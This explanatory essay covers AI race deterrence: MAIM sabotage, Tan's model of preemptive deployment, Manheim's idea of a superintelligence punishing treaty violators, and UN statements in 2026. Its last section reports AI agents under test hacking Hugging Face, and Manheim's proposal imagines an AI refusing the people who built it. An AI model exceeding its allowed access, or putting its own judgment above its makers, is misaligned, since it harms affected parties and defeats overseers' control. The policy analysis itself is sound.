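The clearest trigger for sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest the early stages may already have begun, since AI agents now do much of the engineering. AI's shift from assisting researchers to replacing them is gradual, and Delaney warns that a leading state could use salami tactics, enlarging its data centres and training runs in steps too small to justify an attack.

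Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack. But everyone would know if the grid went down, whereas a recursion could begin inside a company without outsiders noticing. David Abecassis of MIRI fears that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years.

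*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that MAIM requires security at AI projects to be strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to watch the work and sabotage it. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might therefore advise companies not to adopt the strictest level of computer security. A government that followed this advice would make it easier for rivals to steal its best models, a risk it might not accept for the sake of stability.

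### Hidden projects and wider wars

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would find it harder to follow a rival's progress than MAIM's designers admit. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show which models it is training. Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility would make any race more dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but MAIM gives a state an extra reason to hide its work, as Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control would predict.

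Data centres are easy targets for now because their size and heat make them hard to put underground. Delaney expects that attacks would encourage a state to spread training over many sites or build protected ones. This would take time and money, and attackers might already have planted malicious code that made the finished model untrustworthy.

Delaney lists the possible attacks in order of severity:

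1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
2. Covert sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut cables
3. Assassinations of leading researchers
4. Missile strikes on data centres and power supplies
5. Nuclear strikes on AI facilities
6. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across a continent

China would probably start at the top of the list and leave time to negotiate. Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If it did, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These numbers are one researcher's guesses, and they depend on each other, because China is less likely to attack if it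 expects Washington to fight back.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states could rely on sabotage as they rely on nuclear retaliation. Rendall and two colleagues, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think it might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had argued earlier, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) can work only if key governments already believe in it. If a government does not know that others regard its project as a mortal threat, it will treat sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

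In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The second war has since made that example less encouraging, and Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Threats of sabotage also need an assurance, because China has little reason to hold back if it expects the United States to dominate it anyway. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how Washington could reassure rivals that might be tempted into a preventive war. Options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern an AI system's behaviour, using hardware that limits what the system can do, and setting stricter rules on who may use it. Rivals would need to check these safeguards and be confident that Washington could not remove them after winning, which no one yet knows how to guarantee.

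### When a worse catastrophe does not deter

Many people expect the danger of AI to restrain the race by itself if it is large enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a model to argue that it will not. Two countries are racing, and one of them deploys a very powerful AI first. With probability π the AI is safe and the leader wins a prize worth V. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each country D. The leader also pays a development cost, I. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

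leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Leading is better than following whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

Suppose V is 60, I is 10, and the AI has an even chance of being safe. The table also shows what happens if neither country deploys, which Tan's comparison leaves out.

| | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 1,000 |
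|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −30 | −480 |
| Wait while the rival deploys | −50 | −500 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, a country expects to lose by deploying, but deploying first still leaves it 20 better off than waiting for its rival to deploy. Tan calls this range of cases the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that holds back can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more the country must hope to gain before it strikes first.

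Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Suppose that if one country waits, its rival deploys with probability x. Waiting is worth −50x in the milder case, so the country should deploy only if x is above 60 percent. In the worse case, waiting is worth −500x and the threshold rises to 96 percent. A larger catastrophe therefore deters deployment more, as long as each side thinks the other might hold back. The game is then a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman argue. Tan accepts that a high enough risk can sustain cooperation before a race begins, citing a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, but treats the present race as already under way.

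If each government also thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, fear of disaster makes the race worse. For example, if a country gives its own system a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent, its advantage from deploying first rises from 20, before counting the harm from a catastrophe, to 30 if that harm is 100 and to 120 if it is 1,000.

One of Tan's two remedies is a penalty that falls only on the country that deploys. In the first example, a charge of 20 for deploying without a safety certificate would cancel the leader's advantage, though even a catastrophe costing 1,000 could not. Middle powers' threat to isolate a superpower would work in the same way, if they could carry it out. Tan wants governments or companies to deposit the money beforehand because it may be impossible to collect afterwards. But if the penalty were due only when the AI proved unsafe,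 it would have to be twice D to make a country wait as long as would be best for both countries, and nobody could deposit that much.

The other remedy is for the winner to share the prize. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, the follower would need about 45 percent of the prize to remove the incentive to deploy too early. A promise to share is hard to believe if the winner gains the power to break it. Tan also finds that inspections calm the race while both countries are far from success. But they can cause a last-minute sprint, because a follower that learns its rival is about to win may deploy an unsafe system first.

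### Leaving the punishment to the AI

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a different enforcer, the superintelligence that a treaty violator builds. States, companies and others would publicly agree that anyone who breaks a treaty on superintelligence should lose more than they gained by it. The superintelligence would probably learn of the agreement from its training data, and if it shared ordinary human ideas of fairness, it might refuse to reward the people who broke the treaty to build it.

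Having an AI punish defectors would solve second-order free riding, because no state would have to bear the burden of punishing. The threat would also still work after a successful breakout, when sanctions would no longer matter. But a would-be defector must believe the threat. If the penalty were one and a half times the gain, it would deter only a government that thought the AI at least two-thirds likely to impose it. If the government put the chance at one in ten, the penalty would have to be ten times the gain.

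A government could also try to build an AI loyal only to that government. Manheim replies that an AI indifferent to promises would be untrustworthy and so a disaster for its makers too. A leader willing to cheat on the treaty may not be persuaded. Still, the declaration would require almost nothing, and Manheim claims only that it would shift incentives slightly and reinforce other agreements.

### What governments had said by late 2026

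Governments discussed AI more than ever at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, but they did not discuss penalties. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and ask governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

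That last phrase is the closest the signatories came to setting a red line. Like the leaders at Stresa in 1935, they did not say what would happen to a state that crossed it. Four days later the number of countries had risen to 26, still without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

The 20 original signatories could not bring the middle-power agreement into force on their own, even if they all wanted to. Together they have roughly 15 percent of world output and 6 percent of the population, which is below the agreement's threshold for each. Adding India and Japan would take them past both thresholds. Of the four main suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines, only the Netherlands signed at the launch.

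*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the rest of that week. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Emmanuel Macron of France pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

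Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants every country to bar AI companies from its market if they fail basic safety requirements. A middle power could do this alone, and it would be a small step towards the trade restrictions in the middle-power agreement. But it would punish companies rather than states, and no government is known to have endorsed sanctions or force against a state for developing superintelligence.
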